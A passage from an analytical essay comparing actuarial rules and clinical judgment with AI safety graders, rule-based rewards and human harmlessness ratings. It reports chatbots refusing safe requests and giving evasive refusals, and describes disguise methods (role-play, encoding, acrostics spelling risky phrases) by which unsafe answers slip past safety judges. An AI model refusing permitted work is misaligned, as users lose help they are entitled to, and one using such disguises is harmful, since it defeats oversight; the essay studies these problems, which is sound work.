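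The recommendation also influences decisions independently of the information behind it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the person who makes it, perhaps because a judge who releases someone on official advice faces less blame if it goes badly. An override rate is therefore a poor measure of how often judges privately disagree with an algorithm.

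### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues could not estimate individual judges' performance precisely enough to name the best ones with confidence, but the differences between judges were more than luck. A judge who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases did, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second half.

To find out what distinguished the better judges, the researchers split the 62 into two groups. They called a judge "low-skill" if the probability that she did worse than the algorithm was at least 90%, and "high-skill" otherwise. Because even a judge with an 80% chance of being worse than the algorithm counts as high-skill, comparing the groups probably understates how different the very best judges are.

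Better judges did not override the rule less often than other judges, and they had no more years of experience. A law degree, past work as a prosecutor, gender, race and political party made no significant difference either. The only background that mattered was police work, and former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

The two groups also used the algorithm's inputs in nearly the same way. For instance, both were about 13 to 15 points less likely to release somebody on probation or parole than the risk score alone would suggest. Angelova and colleagues then built a model of each group's decisions from these inputs, much as Goldberg had modeled his clinicians. The two models did about equally well, both slightly worse than the algorithm. High-skill judges did better than the model of their own decisions, while low-skill judges did worse than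 theirs.

Whatever the high-skill judges added must therefore have come from information the algorithm didn't use. In this court, that information was limited and fairly easy to trace. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes by video link. Besides the facts the algorithm used, the report included the defendant's race, gender, address, telephone number and detailed charges, and any warning from the pretrial services officer.

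The low-skill judges were much less likely than the others to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though these facts predict little about the risk of misconduct. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult and people for whom the officer had noted an aggravating factor, both of which do predict misconduct. So a person allowed to make exceptions may have useful warnings in front of her and still base her exceptions on something else.

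The groups used bail conditions differently too. Low-skill judges were about 10 points more likely to demand money, although the report didn't include information about what the defendant could afford. High-skill judges more often required treatment for drug or alcohol problems, supervision, or no contact with a victim. In a survey of the judges, high-skill judges reported putting more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on demographic facts, mainly race. Only 28 judges answered, so the survey is only suggestive, but its results are consistent with the court records.

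The researchers also looked at what happened after a judge heard a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime. Such a case gives almost no information about the next defendant, and a different judge had usually made the release decision. Yet judges' release rates fell by 5.4 points over the next four shifts, and most of the additional people detained were ones the algorithm rated low-risk. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants, while the small fall for white defendants could have been chance. Misconduct didn't fall detectably. By the fourth shift, judges had returned to their usual release rate.

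Low-skill judges accounted for the whole effect. Their release rates fell by 5.6 points, while those of high-skill judges hardly moved. Angelova and colleagues cite a similar finding from obstetrics, where doctors who had a bad outcome with one method of delivery were more likely to switch to the other for their next patient, with worse results. A safety rater who has just read a chatbot's instructions for self-harm might likewise mark down the next few harmless answers about sad songs. A developer could test for this by shuffling the order in which raters see answers.

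Meehl's four conditions would have ruled out most of what the low-skill judges relied on, such as a missing telephone number, which has no near-certain link to misconduct. They would also have ruled out much of what the high-skill judges used, such as a history of drug abuse, which doesn't make a missed court date nearly certain. The best judges seem to have gained by giving modest weight to several moderately useful facts, which is how an actuarial table works and isn't much like spotting a broken leg. In principle, the algorithm's designers could add those facts to the points system, as Dawes and colleagues recommend for anything clinicians think a model has missed.

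### Where departing from the rule has helped

The best-supported reason to let people override a rule is that they have information the rule doesn't use. Dawes and colleagues cite Blattberg and Hoch, who compared business managers' forecasts with those of statistical models and concluded that a forecast should be "50% model and 50% manager". The managers had inside information that the models lacked, so the comparison doesn't meet Meehl's condition that both sides use the same data, and it doesn't test which side combines facts better. But a firm still has good reason to ask its managers if it can't add their knowledge to a model in time for the next forecast.

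Angelova and colleagues report a similar result from radiology. When Agarwal and others gave radiologists an algorithm's predictions, the radiologists were no more likely on average to make a correct decision unless they also had contextual information about the patient. Angelova and colleagues also cite a study by Finkelstein and others, which found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines about medication. Doctors presumably want good treatment for themselves and their families, so they may know when a guideline doesn't fit. But departing from a guideline isn't evidence of better health, so doctors could also be as overconfident about their own families' treatment as they are about their patients'.

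The study closest to the question of exceptions concerns a telephone hotline for reports of child maltreatment. According to the 2022 draft of a paper by Angelova and colleagues, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that hotline workers were more likely to override an algorithm's recommendation when the algorithm had calculated it incorrectly. So the workers had some ability to tell which recommendations to distrust.

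This is good evidence that people can tell sound verdicts from unsound ones, but weaker evidence that their overrides improve accuracy overall. Angelova and colleagues point out that the study couldn't measure the effect on accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of recommendations are miscalculated, and that workers override 40% of those and 20% of the rest. They are twice as likely to override a miscalculated recommendation as a correctly calculated one. But in 1,000 calls they would correct 20 miscalculated recommendations and reverse 190 correctly calculated ones. If all 190 were right, accuracy would fall by 17 points. For their overrides to improve accuracy, workers would have to reverse fewer than about 2% of the correctly calculated recommendations.

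A miscalculated score is also more like a parole clerk's typing error than a broken leg, because rerunning the calculation with the correct inputs would have fixed the score for every call.

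## Whether a model grading against a written policy counts as an actuarial rule

The points system in the bail study is an actuarial rule because it is based on local records and always gives the same file the same score. A policy-conditioned grader looks similar, since it judges every chatbot answer against the same written policy. But most of the evidence for actuarial rules comes from rules like the bail score, so it may not apply to a grader that reaches its verdicts differently.

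The 2024 paper by Mu and colleagues is a good test case because it describes every step of its method, rule-based rewards. Its largest model was about the size of GPT-4, so newer graders are probably more capable. But later methods for training on written rules still rely on a language model to decide whether an answer satisfies a rule, as Lyu and Rahmani (2026) point out in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*.

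### From a policy to a score

Before grading an answer, the system has to decide whether the request calls for a hard refusal, a soft refusal or compliance. Software classified the 5,871 training requests, and Mu and colleagues also had human labels for them. The human labels agreed with the software on 96% of the requests it marked for soft refusal, 90% of those it marked for hard refusal and 85% of those it marked for compliance. When the software misclassified a request, the grader applied the wrong part of the policy, however accurately it assessed the answer.

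The grader then judges whether narrow statements about the answer are true, such as that it contains a short apology, insults the user or includes disallowed content. Each type of response uses only some of the 21 statements. The researchers split up the policy because they had noticed that language models do better on narrow questions than when they rate an answer against a whole policy. The system uses the grader's probability of "yes" instead of a yes or no, so a slightly preachy refusal might score 0.4 for being judgmental.

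From these probabilities the system also estimates how likely the answer is to fall into each of five classes, ranging from ideal to containing disallowed content. For a hard refusal this gives 20 numbers, 15 from the statements and 5 from the classes. A weighted sum of them goes on top of the score from an ordinary reward model:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

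Here $p$ is the request and $c$ is the chatbot's answer. $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's score, which in the main experiment reflected only people's rankings of helpfulness. Each $\phi_i$ is one of the 20 numbers and $w_i$ is its weight.

To fit the weights, the researchers needed answers whose correct order they knew, so they had a language model write four answers to each request. If the request called for a hard refusal, one answer was a perfect refusal, two were refusals with random faults such as scolding, and one did what the user had asked. The policy determines how these should rank. A fitting program then looked for the weights that made this penalty as small as possible:

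$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{D}|} \sum_{(p,c_a,c_b)} \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\big)$$

In each pair, $c_a$ is the answer that ranks higher under the policy, and $|\mathbb{D}|$ is the number of pairs. A pair adds nothing to the penalty if $c_a$ scores at least one point higher than the other answer.

Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to the scolding refusal and 1.5 to the short one in the example of the user who wants to open his neighbour's car, which makes a penalty of 1.5. An apology has a weight of 0.6 and judgmental language a weight of −1.2. The grader scores the short refusal 0.95 for apology and 0.05 for judgment, and the scolding one 0.05 and 0.90. Adding the weighted scores raises the short refusal's total to 2.01 and lowers the scolding one's to 0.95. The short refusal now leads by 1.06, and the penalty falls to zero.

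The exact weights mattered about as little as they did in Robyn Dawes's work on improper linear models. Mu and colleagues also tried hand-picked weights, spaced from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for disallowed content. A mid-sized chatbot trained with these weights scored 93.1 on a combined measure of safety and willingness to answer, against 94.1 with fitted weights. But only 2.9% of its refusals had the ideal form, compared with 76.7% for the fitted version. Multiplying the hand-picked weights by ten raised that share to 67.5% and left the combined score almost unchanged at 92.9. The original weights had been too small relative to the reward model's score, and their overall size matters more than their exact proportions.

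### How accurate the grader's answers are

The sum depends on the grader's answers, and in 2024 these were accurate only if the grader was a large model. The researchers compared the answers of four sizes of model with their own hand labels. They also measured how often the total reward computed with each grader ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one. The last column gives this error rate for requests the chatbot should answer.

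| Grader | Computing power used in training, relative to the largest | Yes/no answers correct | Ideal answer ranked too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 1.5% |

The smallest grader did worse than a coin flip, which would get about half of the yes/no answers right. The large grader's accuracy varied by question. It was 99.6% for threatening language but only 82.9% for whether an answer was complete and accurate.

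The large grader ranked the ideal hard refusal too low in only 0.28% of comparisons, even though its accuracy per question was 93.6%. At that accuracy, if errors were independent, it would judge all 15 statements about a hard refusal correctly only about 37% of the time. A weighted sum can still rank responses correctly when one or two answers are wrong, if the others favor the right ranking, which is an advantage over a checklist that rejects a response for any single fault.

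Both kinds of figure probably overstate the grader's accuracy. The yes/no accuracy comes from the same 518 hand-labelled answers that the researchers used to tune the wording of the questions, so it doesn't meet Meehl's condition of testing on fresh cases. The ranking test used answers written to have specific faults, and the researchers checked for those faults with their own grader, along with other filters. Answers that confused the grader may therefore have been removed before the test.

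### A contest scored by the policy

In the paper's main result, a chatbot trained with rule-based rewards had an F1 score of 97.1, while one trained on human safety ratings had a score of 91.7. Taken at face value, this is a win for the rule like the ones in Meehl's box score. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of answers without disallowed content and the share of safe requests that the chatbot didn't refuse, so a low value for either lowers the score.

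| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings added | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model and the human annotators were applying the same policy, so the experiment didn't compare a rule with clinical judgment. The annotators knew the content and behaviour policies, had labelled similar requests for several months and followed detailed instructions on how to score each answer. The researchers on the team who scored the final chatbots didn't know which chatbot had written which answer, but they were also applying the policy. The criterion was therefore compliance with the policy, and the experiment can't show whether following the policy makes a chatbot safer than following people's unaided sense of harm.

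The human ratings also affected training less directly than the grader did. The grader scored each new answer, while the human ratings made up only about 1% of the data for a reward model. The first chatbot that Mu and colleagues trained on human ratings refused every safe request in their test. They traced this to their instructions, which asked annotators for varied answers but didn't say how often these should include a bad refusal. Only a third of the safe requests had one, so the reward model's training data had three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The researchers replaced some answers with stock refusals and trained again, and the 91.7 comes from this second attempt. Part of the remaining gap may be due to this indirect use of the ratings rather than to mistakes by the annotators.

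Whether 97.1 is better than 91.7 also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The chatbot trained on human ratings produced no disallowed content in this test. The one trained with rules produced it in 2.7% of its answers, but its refusal rate on safe requests was 12.3 percentage points lower. A developer who thinks an unsafe answer is five times as bad as a needless refusal would prefer the chatbot trained on human ratings.

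This doesn't show up in the F1 score, which is 95.8 even for a chatbot with no safety training, partly because the scorers judged that 283 of the test requests should get an answer and only 70 a hard refusal. On 790 unsafe requests from real conversations, the same chatbot avoided disallowed content only 69% of the time, compared with 96% for the one trained with rule-based rewards and nearly 100% for the one trained with human ratings.

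All the tests also used only requests that the policy covered. The researchers wrote or collected internal requests and assigned each to a category in the policy. They took the real conversations that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe. From XSTest, a public set of harmless requests that look dangerous, they kept 198 and removed 52 that fell outside the policy. This made sense for checking whether a chatbot had learned the policy, but it removed about a fifth of the harmless requests that people outside OpenAI had thought worth testing, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the policy doesn't cover a request.

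### Where the analogy holds

Grading against a policy shares some of the qualities that made actuarial rules successful. The criteria are explicit, others can check how those criteria lead to a verdict, and the same features always get the same weights.

Explicit criteria help human raters as well as machines. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers used 23 written rules to train DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. A participant saw one rule, such as a ban on threatening statements, tried to talk the chatbot into breaking it, and then judged whether it had. The researchers trained a classifier on these judgments to predict whether a conversation broke a given rule. They report that asking about one rule at a time gave more targeted judgments and a more efficient classifier than asking about harm in general.

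Some of Sparrow's rules contain their own exceptions. One forbids financial advice but allows general answers about investment, an exception that is like one of Meehl's "Stop" items written into the rule. Participants who had completed a tutorial and comprehension checks still didn't always agree about whether the chatbot had broken a rule.

Lyu and Rahmani went further than either group in making verdicts checkable. In their system, the language model Llama-3.3-70B records the topic and nine yes/no attributes of a request and an answer, such as whether the user asks for step-by-step instructions and whether the answer is a refusal. Eight written rules then turn these attributes into one of five verdicts. For example, if the topic is sensitive and the user asks for a method, refusing is a "justified refusal" and giving substantive information is "harmful compliance". A fixed ranking of the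 verdicts decides which of two answers is better.

Once the system has stored the attributes, the remaining steps are strictly mechanical. Lyu and Rahmani recomputed all 465 of their training labels from the records without running the language model again. Someone who disagrees with a label can check whether the attributes, the rule or the ranking produced it. Lyu and Rahmani also used a solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can hold together, to show that no two rules could give conflicting verdicts on the same attributes.

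Their system has coverage gaps that can be counted. Ten topics and nine yes/no attributes allow 5,120 combinations, and 476 of them, about 9%, match no rule and get no label. But the count misses gaps that depend on facts the system doesn't record. For example, it doesn't record whether a child is locked in a car, so it would treat a request for help in that situation like any other request about getting into a car and label a refusal justified.

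### Weights without outcomes

Rule-based rewards differ from an actuarial rule in where their weights come from. An actuarial rule is based on recorded outcomes, but rule-based rewards use none. Their weights are fitted to reproduce the ranking that the policy already prescribes. If the policy is wrong about a kind of request, a good fit reproduces the mistake and still has a low error rate.

Fitting a rule's weights to outcomes can correct its authors' mistakes in a way that fitting them to the authors' own rankings can't. Burgess counted whether a prisoner had ever held a job because experts thought employment was a good sign. If employment had made no difference to reoffending, a researcher who fitted weights to the parole records would have given it a weight near zero. The example policy in Mu and colleagues requires a hard refusal to include an apology. Their data can't show whether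 apologies prevent any harm, or make users less likely to look elsewhere, because an answer without an apology ranks lower by definition.

Sparrow's classifier is a little closer to an actuarial rule because it learned from records. But those records are of people's verdicts, so the classifier is more like Goldberg's models of his clinicians' judgments than like a mortality table.

This also limits how far the older arguments for rules apply. Recht's derivation relies on recorded frequencies of outcomes, which a safety policy doesn't contain, so it doesn't show that the policy would do better than a rater. The lens model does support the narrower claim that a perfectly consistent machine trying to apply a policy should follow it more closely than a person trying to apply the same policy. Following the policy more closely produces safer answers only if the policy is right about which answers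 are harmful.

Dawes's results on equal weights offer some reassurance here, because the people who write a policy probably know whether scolding or instructions for making a weapon should count for or against a response. But Dawes could check his models against students' grades and patients' diagnoses. If nobody has checked a policy against outcomes, a model that applies it only automates its writers' judgment, like the program that prints a psychologist's conclusions.

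### Reading a clause

The inputs also differ. A clerk counting previous convictions interprets almost nothing, but a grader has to decide whether an answer is "judgmental" or whether a user wants "actionable steps". Those decisions are closer to clinical judgment, even if the arithmetic that follows is mechanical.

Lyu and Rahmani compared their model's readings of 200 requests with the most common answer among six human raters. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.87 for whether the user asks for a specific method, but only 0.46 for whether the user asks for ordered steps and 0.48 for whether the request is about learning or research. The model marked 43 requests as asking for steps when the raters had not, and never made the opposite mistake. Under the rules, the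 chatbot should refuse requests for steps on sensitive topics, so this error pushes labels towards refusal. Lyu and Rahmani didn't measure how often it changed a final label, and the raters' most common answer isn't a perfect standard.

For eight of the 200 requests, the model wrote a refusal or a message of support instead of filling in the attributes. All eight were among the 22 harmful requests about self-harm, where a missing label could matter most.

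Lyu and Rahmani also measured how much the separate combining step matters. They gave the same language model a one-sentence description of each rule and asked it for a verdict directly. On 443 pairs of answers where both methods expressed a preference, the direct verdict contradicted the rule-based label in 93 (21%). The policy was almost the same in both methods, but in one the model weighed the facts itself and in the other fixed rules did. The study detected no difference in how often chatbots trained on the two sets of labels refused toxic requests, but the one trained on rule-based labels refused fewer harmless requests (40.5% against 45.6%). This is modest evidence for the fixed rules, because the rule system selected the pairs and both chatbots refused far too often.

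#### Changing the words of the policy

A grader that follows a policy should change its verdicts when the policy changes and keep them when only the wording does. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this with records of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. A language model read each record along with a safety policy and judged the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe. The researchers made three kinds of comparison:

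- They ran the identical prompt three times, at the setting that should make the output least random, to see how often the verdict changed for no reason.
- They rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, by rearranging sentences, swapping synonyms or moving the exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each rewrite kept the same obligations, scope, exceptions and threshold.
- They replaced a strict policy with a lenient one about the same risks, for example changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations".

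The table shows how many verdicts changed in each comparison. The middle column subtracts the changes expected from rerunning the same prompt, so it can be slightly negative.

| Judge model | Identical prompt | Reworded policy, beyond the identical-prompt rate | Strict policy made lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
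| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

All five judges sometimes changed their verdict on an identical prompt, so none of them is a mechanical rule when used this way. A developer could reduce this variation by running each judge several times and taking the majority verdict, or could store the first verdict, as Lyu and Rahmani store their attributes. Storing it makes the record reproducible but doesn't make the verdict more accurate.

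The judges in Weng and colleagues' study clearly responded to what the policy meant, though some also responded a little to how it was phrased. Making the policy lenient changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and all but one of the changes were from unsafe to safe. The largest effect of any single type of rewording was 10.4%. These figures don't support the paper's claim that the judges responded to real and meaningless changes with "comparable strength".

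Rewording the policy had a small effect, but for three of the four smaller judges, moving the exceptions to the front changed more verdicts than any other rewording. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it changed 9.1%. This is a problem because a developer would keep adding exceptions after each broken-leg case, and their order shouldn't matter. Weng and colleagues also found that adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and audit dates changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. The 10.5% was for GPT-5.4-mini, which changed 6.8% of its verdicts even when its input stayed the same.

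They also report that, of the verdicts that changed, 18% to 43% were on clear cases under rewordings that kept the meaning. Some of these changes come from the randomness that the identical prompts revealed. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the study, is the plainest example. Its verdicts were no less stable when prompts were reworded than when the same prompts were rerun, yet 31% of its changes fell into this group. Its inconsistency looks like noise rather than sensitivity to wording. That is encouraging about larger models, but one model can't establish a trend.

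The last column of the table suggests that differences between judges are a bigger problem than wording. All five judges saw the same kind of records and the same two policies, but the lenient policy changed twice as many of DeepSeek's verdicts as of Claude Haiku's. The judges evidently differed about how serious a "clear and significant" violation has to be. On identical cases, pairs of judges agreed on only 63% to 88% of verdicts. A developer who switches judges without changing the policy may therefore end up enforcing a different standard.

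Some of this instability comes from the sample. Only about a tenth of the cases were ambiguous in the benchmark that supplied most of them, but the researchers made ambiguous cases half of their main sample to study them. Rewording still had an effect on the clear cases, between 2.7% and 6.5% for the four smaller judges.

#### Policies the grader hasn't met before

Some companies now sell or release graders that take any written policy along with the text to be judged. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares several on a test set of policies that the paper's own model hadn't seen in training. It scores each grader by F1, which combines the share of real violations the grader caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. Three graders with fixed categories scored between 71 and 78. The graders that can take a new policy scored between 78 and 88, and a general-purpose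 model, Gemma 4 26B, scored 89. Reading the policy evidently helps, though even the best graders make a fair number of mistakes.

One of the graders was gpt-oss-safeguard, a model OpenAI released in 2025 that reasons in writing before giving a verdict. The 20-billion-parameter version scored 86.7 when set to reason briefly and 77.7 when set to reason at length, which took about eight times as long. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but it shows that reasoning longer about a clause doesn't always lead to a better reading of it.

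These rankings need some caution, because Kazemi Rad and colleagues work for the bank Capital One and were comparing their own model with its rivals. Language models also generated the reference verdicts, and people checked their quality, so a high score partly means that one language model agrees with others.

#### Answers in disguise

Graders do much worse when users disguise risky requests. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, gave four chatbots 538 risky requests in Chinese and 8,877 disguised versions of them, using 21 methods such as role-play, encoding or splitting the text into fragments. Seven automated safety judges then graded the answers. On the plain requests, most judges disagreed with the reference labels in fewer than 8% of cases in most categories. On the disguised ones, the best judge caught 64% of the unsafe answers and the worst caught 23%, while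 individual judges wrongly flagged between 3% and 69% of the safe answers.

Some of this spread is the threshold trade-off that also appears in tests of medical rules. One judge, Qwen3Guard, can label an answer disputed. Counting those answers as unsafe raised the share of unsafe answers it caught from 45% to 60%, but also raised its false-alarm rate from 7% to 15%. This moved the cut-off but did not make the judge better at telling safe answers from unsafe ones.

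Other failures were, in Meehl's terms, failures to collect a fact rather than to combine facts, and had nothing to do with the policy's thresholds or clauses. One disguise was to ask the chatbot for lines of text whose first characters spelled out a risky phrase, and the seven judges caught between 1% and 14% of the unsafe answers. Improving the policy would not help a grader that didn't notice the hidden phrase.

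The study is weaker evidence about how well graders follow a policy. Yang and colleagues formatted each case with the judge's recommended template, so the judges apparently applied their built-in categories rather than the policy behind the reference labels. Four language models produced most of those labels, and three experts checked samples.

Some of the judges' errors may therefore be disagreements about policy. In one example, the user asks for a Chinese translation of a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and dismisses talk of its dangers, and the chatbot translates it accurately. The reference label is unsafe, because the benchmark's policy treats a faithful translation of harmful content as harmful, but one of the judges marked it safe. Under the example policy in Mu and colleagues, by contrast, a chatbot should usually fulfil requests to translate erotic material.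 A grader that had learned that policy perfectly would still make what count as errors on a benchmark with the stricter one.

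## What human harmlessness ratings record, and what they can be checked against

An accurate translation of a sentence praising smoking is unsafe under one benchmark's policy and acceptable under another's, so a grader's error rate depends on who wrote the labels. Human ratings seem to avoid this problem because people can judge whether an answer is harmful without consulting either policy. A rating's usefulness depends on the question the rater answered, what the rater knows, and whether a second rater would agree.

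### How researchers collect the ratings

One well-documented example is Anthropic's early data, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. In one version of the task, they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. Red-teaming produced about 44,000 comparisons.

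The researchers largely let workers use their own intuitions about what counts as harmful, because they expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down. That is close to a definition of clinical judgment. Workers could also say how strongly they preferred one reply to the other, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, so a rater who was appalled by a reply had the same influence as one who found it somewhat worse.

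At one stage, about 20 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for such tasks, had supplied some 80% of the data. The researchers chose whom to keep based on how well the workers wrote and how varied their conversations were, and didn't check whether the workers' choices matched anyone else's. For a related Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) hired 324 US workers, of whom 115 filled in a survey about themselves. None of the 115 was under 25, and about two thirds had a degree, compared with a third of Americans. Ganguli and colleagues doubted that every worker knew enough chemistry or weapons engineering to tell whether a reply about making a bomb was dangerous.

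By 2025, automated graders did most of the rating in published safety tests. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 39 used a specialised classifier, 35 used a language model as judge, and 13 used human annotators. Some used more than one. People now often check the automated judge. In *SHARD* (2026), three Mechanical Turk workers compared each pair of replies and chose the more helpful and the more harmless, or a tie, so that researchers could see whether the model Gemma 4 31B had judged the same way. These workers answered nearly the same question as in 2022. In *BabelSafe* (2026), ten annotators per item instead saw one written safety rule and said whether the item broke it.

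A large developer's in-house rating may look quite different. Published papers are of limited help in checking this, because even the major ones on training with human feedback mostly omit how much the raters agreed, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026).

### How often raters agree

Bai and colleagues reported that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers chose the same reply about 63% of the time, on about 320 comparisons that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness. This is poor agreement, only about a quarter of the way from the 50% expected if both chose at random to 100%.

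The largest reward model, trained to predict the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. Goldberg's models of clinicians similarly outperformed the clinicians. In both cases, the likely reason is that a model leaves out some of the inconsistency of the people it imitates. The researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, though, because the model predicted the workers' choices several points less accurately on it than on the full test set.

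Other studies show how much the question matters. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two annotators used a fixed rubric to judge whether the model had refused, and they agreed on 183 of 185 responses. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated harm on a five-point scale. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) covers 225 prompts chosen because a strong safety classifier had misjudged similar prompts. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read 1,000 transcripts and judge how successfully the attacker had made the model "say something bad". Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to score replies about mental health on eight qualities.

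| Study | What the raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* | Whether the response refused | 0.95 |
| *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* | Harm, on five points | 0.80 |
| *Paved with True Intents* | Harmful or safe, on borderline prompts | 0.55 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Success of an attack, yes or no | 0.55 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Success of an attack, on five points, with the attacker as a fourth rater | 0.32 |
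| Jafari and colleagues | Eight qualities of replies about mental health | 0.09 to 0.30 |

The studies used different statistics (kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation). On all three, 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is no better than chance, but because the statistics differ, small gaps between rows mean little. The large gaps suggest that people agree well on what a response does, such as refusing, and less well on whether it is harmful, particularly when researchers have picked hard cases.

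The 0.80 for 17 raters is an average, and the values for individual models range from 0.82 for GPT-4o's replies to 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's. The lower value doesn't necessarily mean that Claude's replies were harder to judge, because a few stray scores can lower such a statistic a lot when nearly all of a model's replies get the same rating.

People and automated judges also agree more on clear cases. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of chatbots in South Asian languages, agreement between GPT-4o and human annotators had a kappa of 0.71 on harmful instructions and 0.56 on tricky or ambiguous prompts. BabelSafe's annotators agreed with a language model's labels 81.6% of the time overall, but only 72.6% of the time for responses written to sit close to a policy's boundary.

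### Why thin instructions produce caution

A rater who considers only harm has little reason to mark down a refusal. Suppose she compares a cautious reply with a helpful one for each of 100 sensitive requests, 95 of them from innocent users. She never sees more harm in the cautious reply, so she prefers it all 100 times, and a chatbot trained on her ratings learns to give the 95 innocent users unhelpful replies.

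Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that many of their models gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, for example recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their procedure made this worse. Workers picked the more harmful reply, so the models learned what to avoid, but the data contained almost nothing about what a good answer to a dangerous request would be. A model could score well by replying "I can't answer that". The researchers had hoped for a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain its objection and perhaps talk the user out of a bad plan, and they decided that future workers should choose the best reply instead. One aim of a later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), was to remove evasive answers.

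Mu and colleagues also warn that underspecified instructions can make a chatbot too cautious or judgmental. Their annotators who favoured replies with a US suicide hotline number presumably pictured a user like themselves, or saw any hotline number as the careful choice. Neither mistake is random, so hiring more annotators with the same assumptions would only have made the preference look better supported. Adding a line such as "don't assume the user's country" to the instructions would probably have corrected the preference.

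Better instructions don't always fix excessive caution, however. OpenAI's annotators had detailed instructions in the main experiment, yet the first chatbot trained on their ratings refused every safe request in the test.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 language models safety instructions at three levels of detail. The models refused more readily as the instructions became more explicit, but they didn't get detectably better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. Human raters may react differently, since they can ask what an instruction means.

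### Noise or information

The usual response to disagreement among raters is to average their ratings. This works if raters' errors are independent, and it worked for Goldberg's clinicians. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) supports this approach. Its raters mostly differed by one step on a five-point scale, and the paper concludes that the raters didn't interpret harm in fundamentally different ways. When raters disagreed in *Paved with True Intents*, they also mostly differed by one step.

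That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the size of a disagreement can't show whether it would happen again. If one rater is always one step stricter than another, their ratings always differ by one step, and none of that difference is noise.

The opposing view is that we can learn something about people from differences between raters. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo and colleagues (2023) collected more than 2.5 million safety ratings on only 1,340 conversations between people and chatbots, to compare groups of raters on the same material. The raters came from two locales and were divided by gender, three age groups and five ethnic groups. According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), the dataset's premise is that differences of opinion reflect diversity and not bias. Jafari and colleagues report that demographic factors systematically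 predicted disagreement among the raters. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed before anyone can use such findings to make decisions about safety.

Jafari and colleagues make a stronger claim, because their raters were experts with similar training. The team wrote prompts about conditions ranging from ADHD to psychosis, varied the severity of the symptoms and how openly the user described them, and collected 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists scored every reply with the same calibrated rubric. The psychiatrists' agreement never exceeded 0.30, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most, and highest on ADHD.

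The psychiatrists also disagreed in consistent directions, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on the five-point scales. In interviews, one described putting safety first, another described trying above all to keep the patient engaged, and the third stressed the patient's culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that no amount of averaging would produce a true score.

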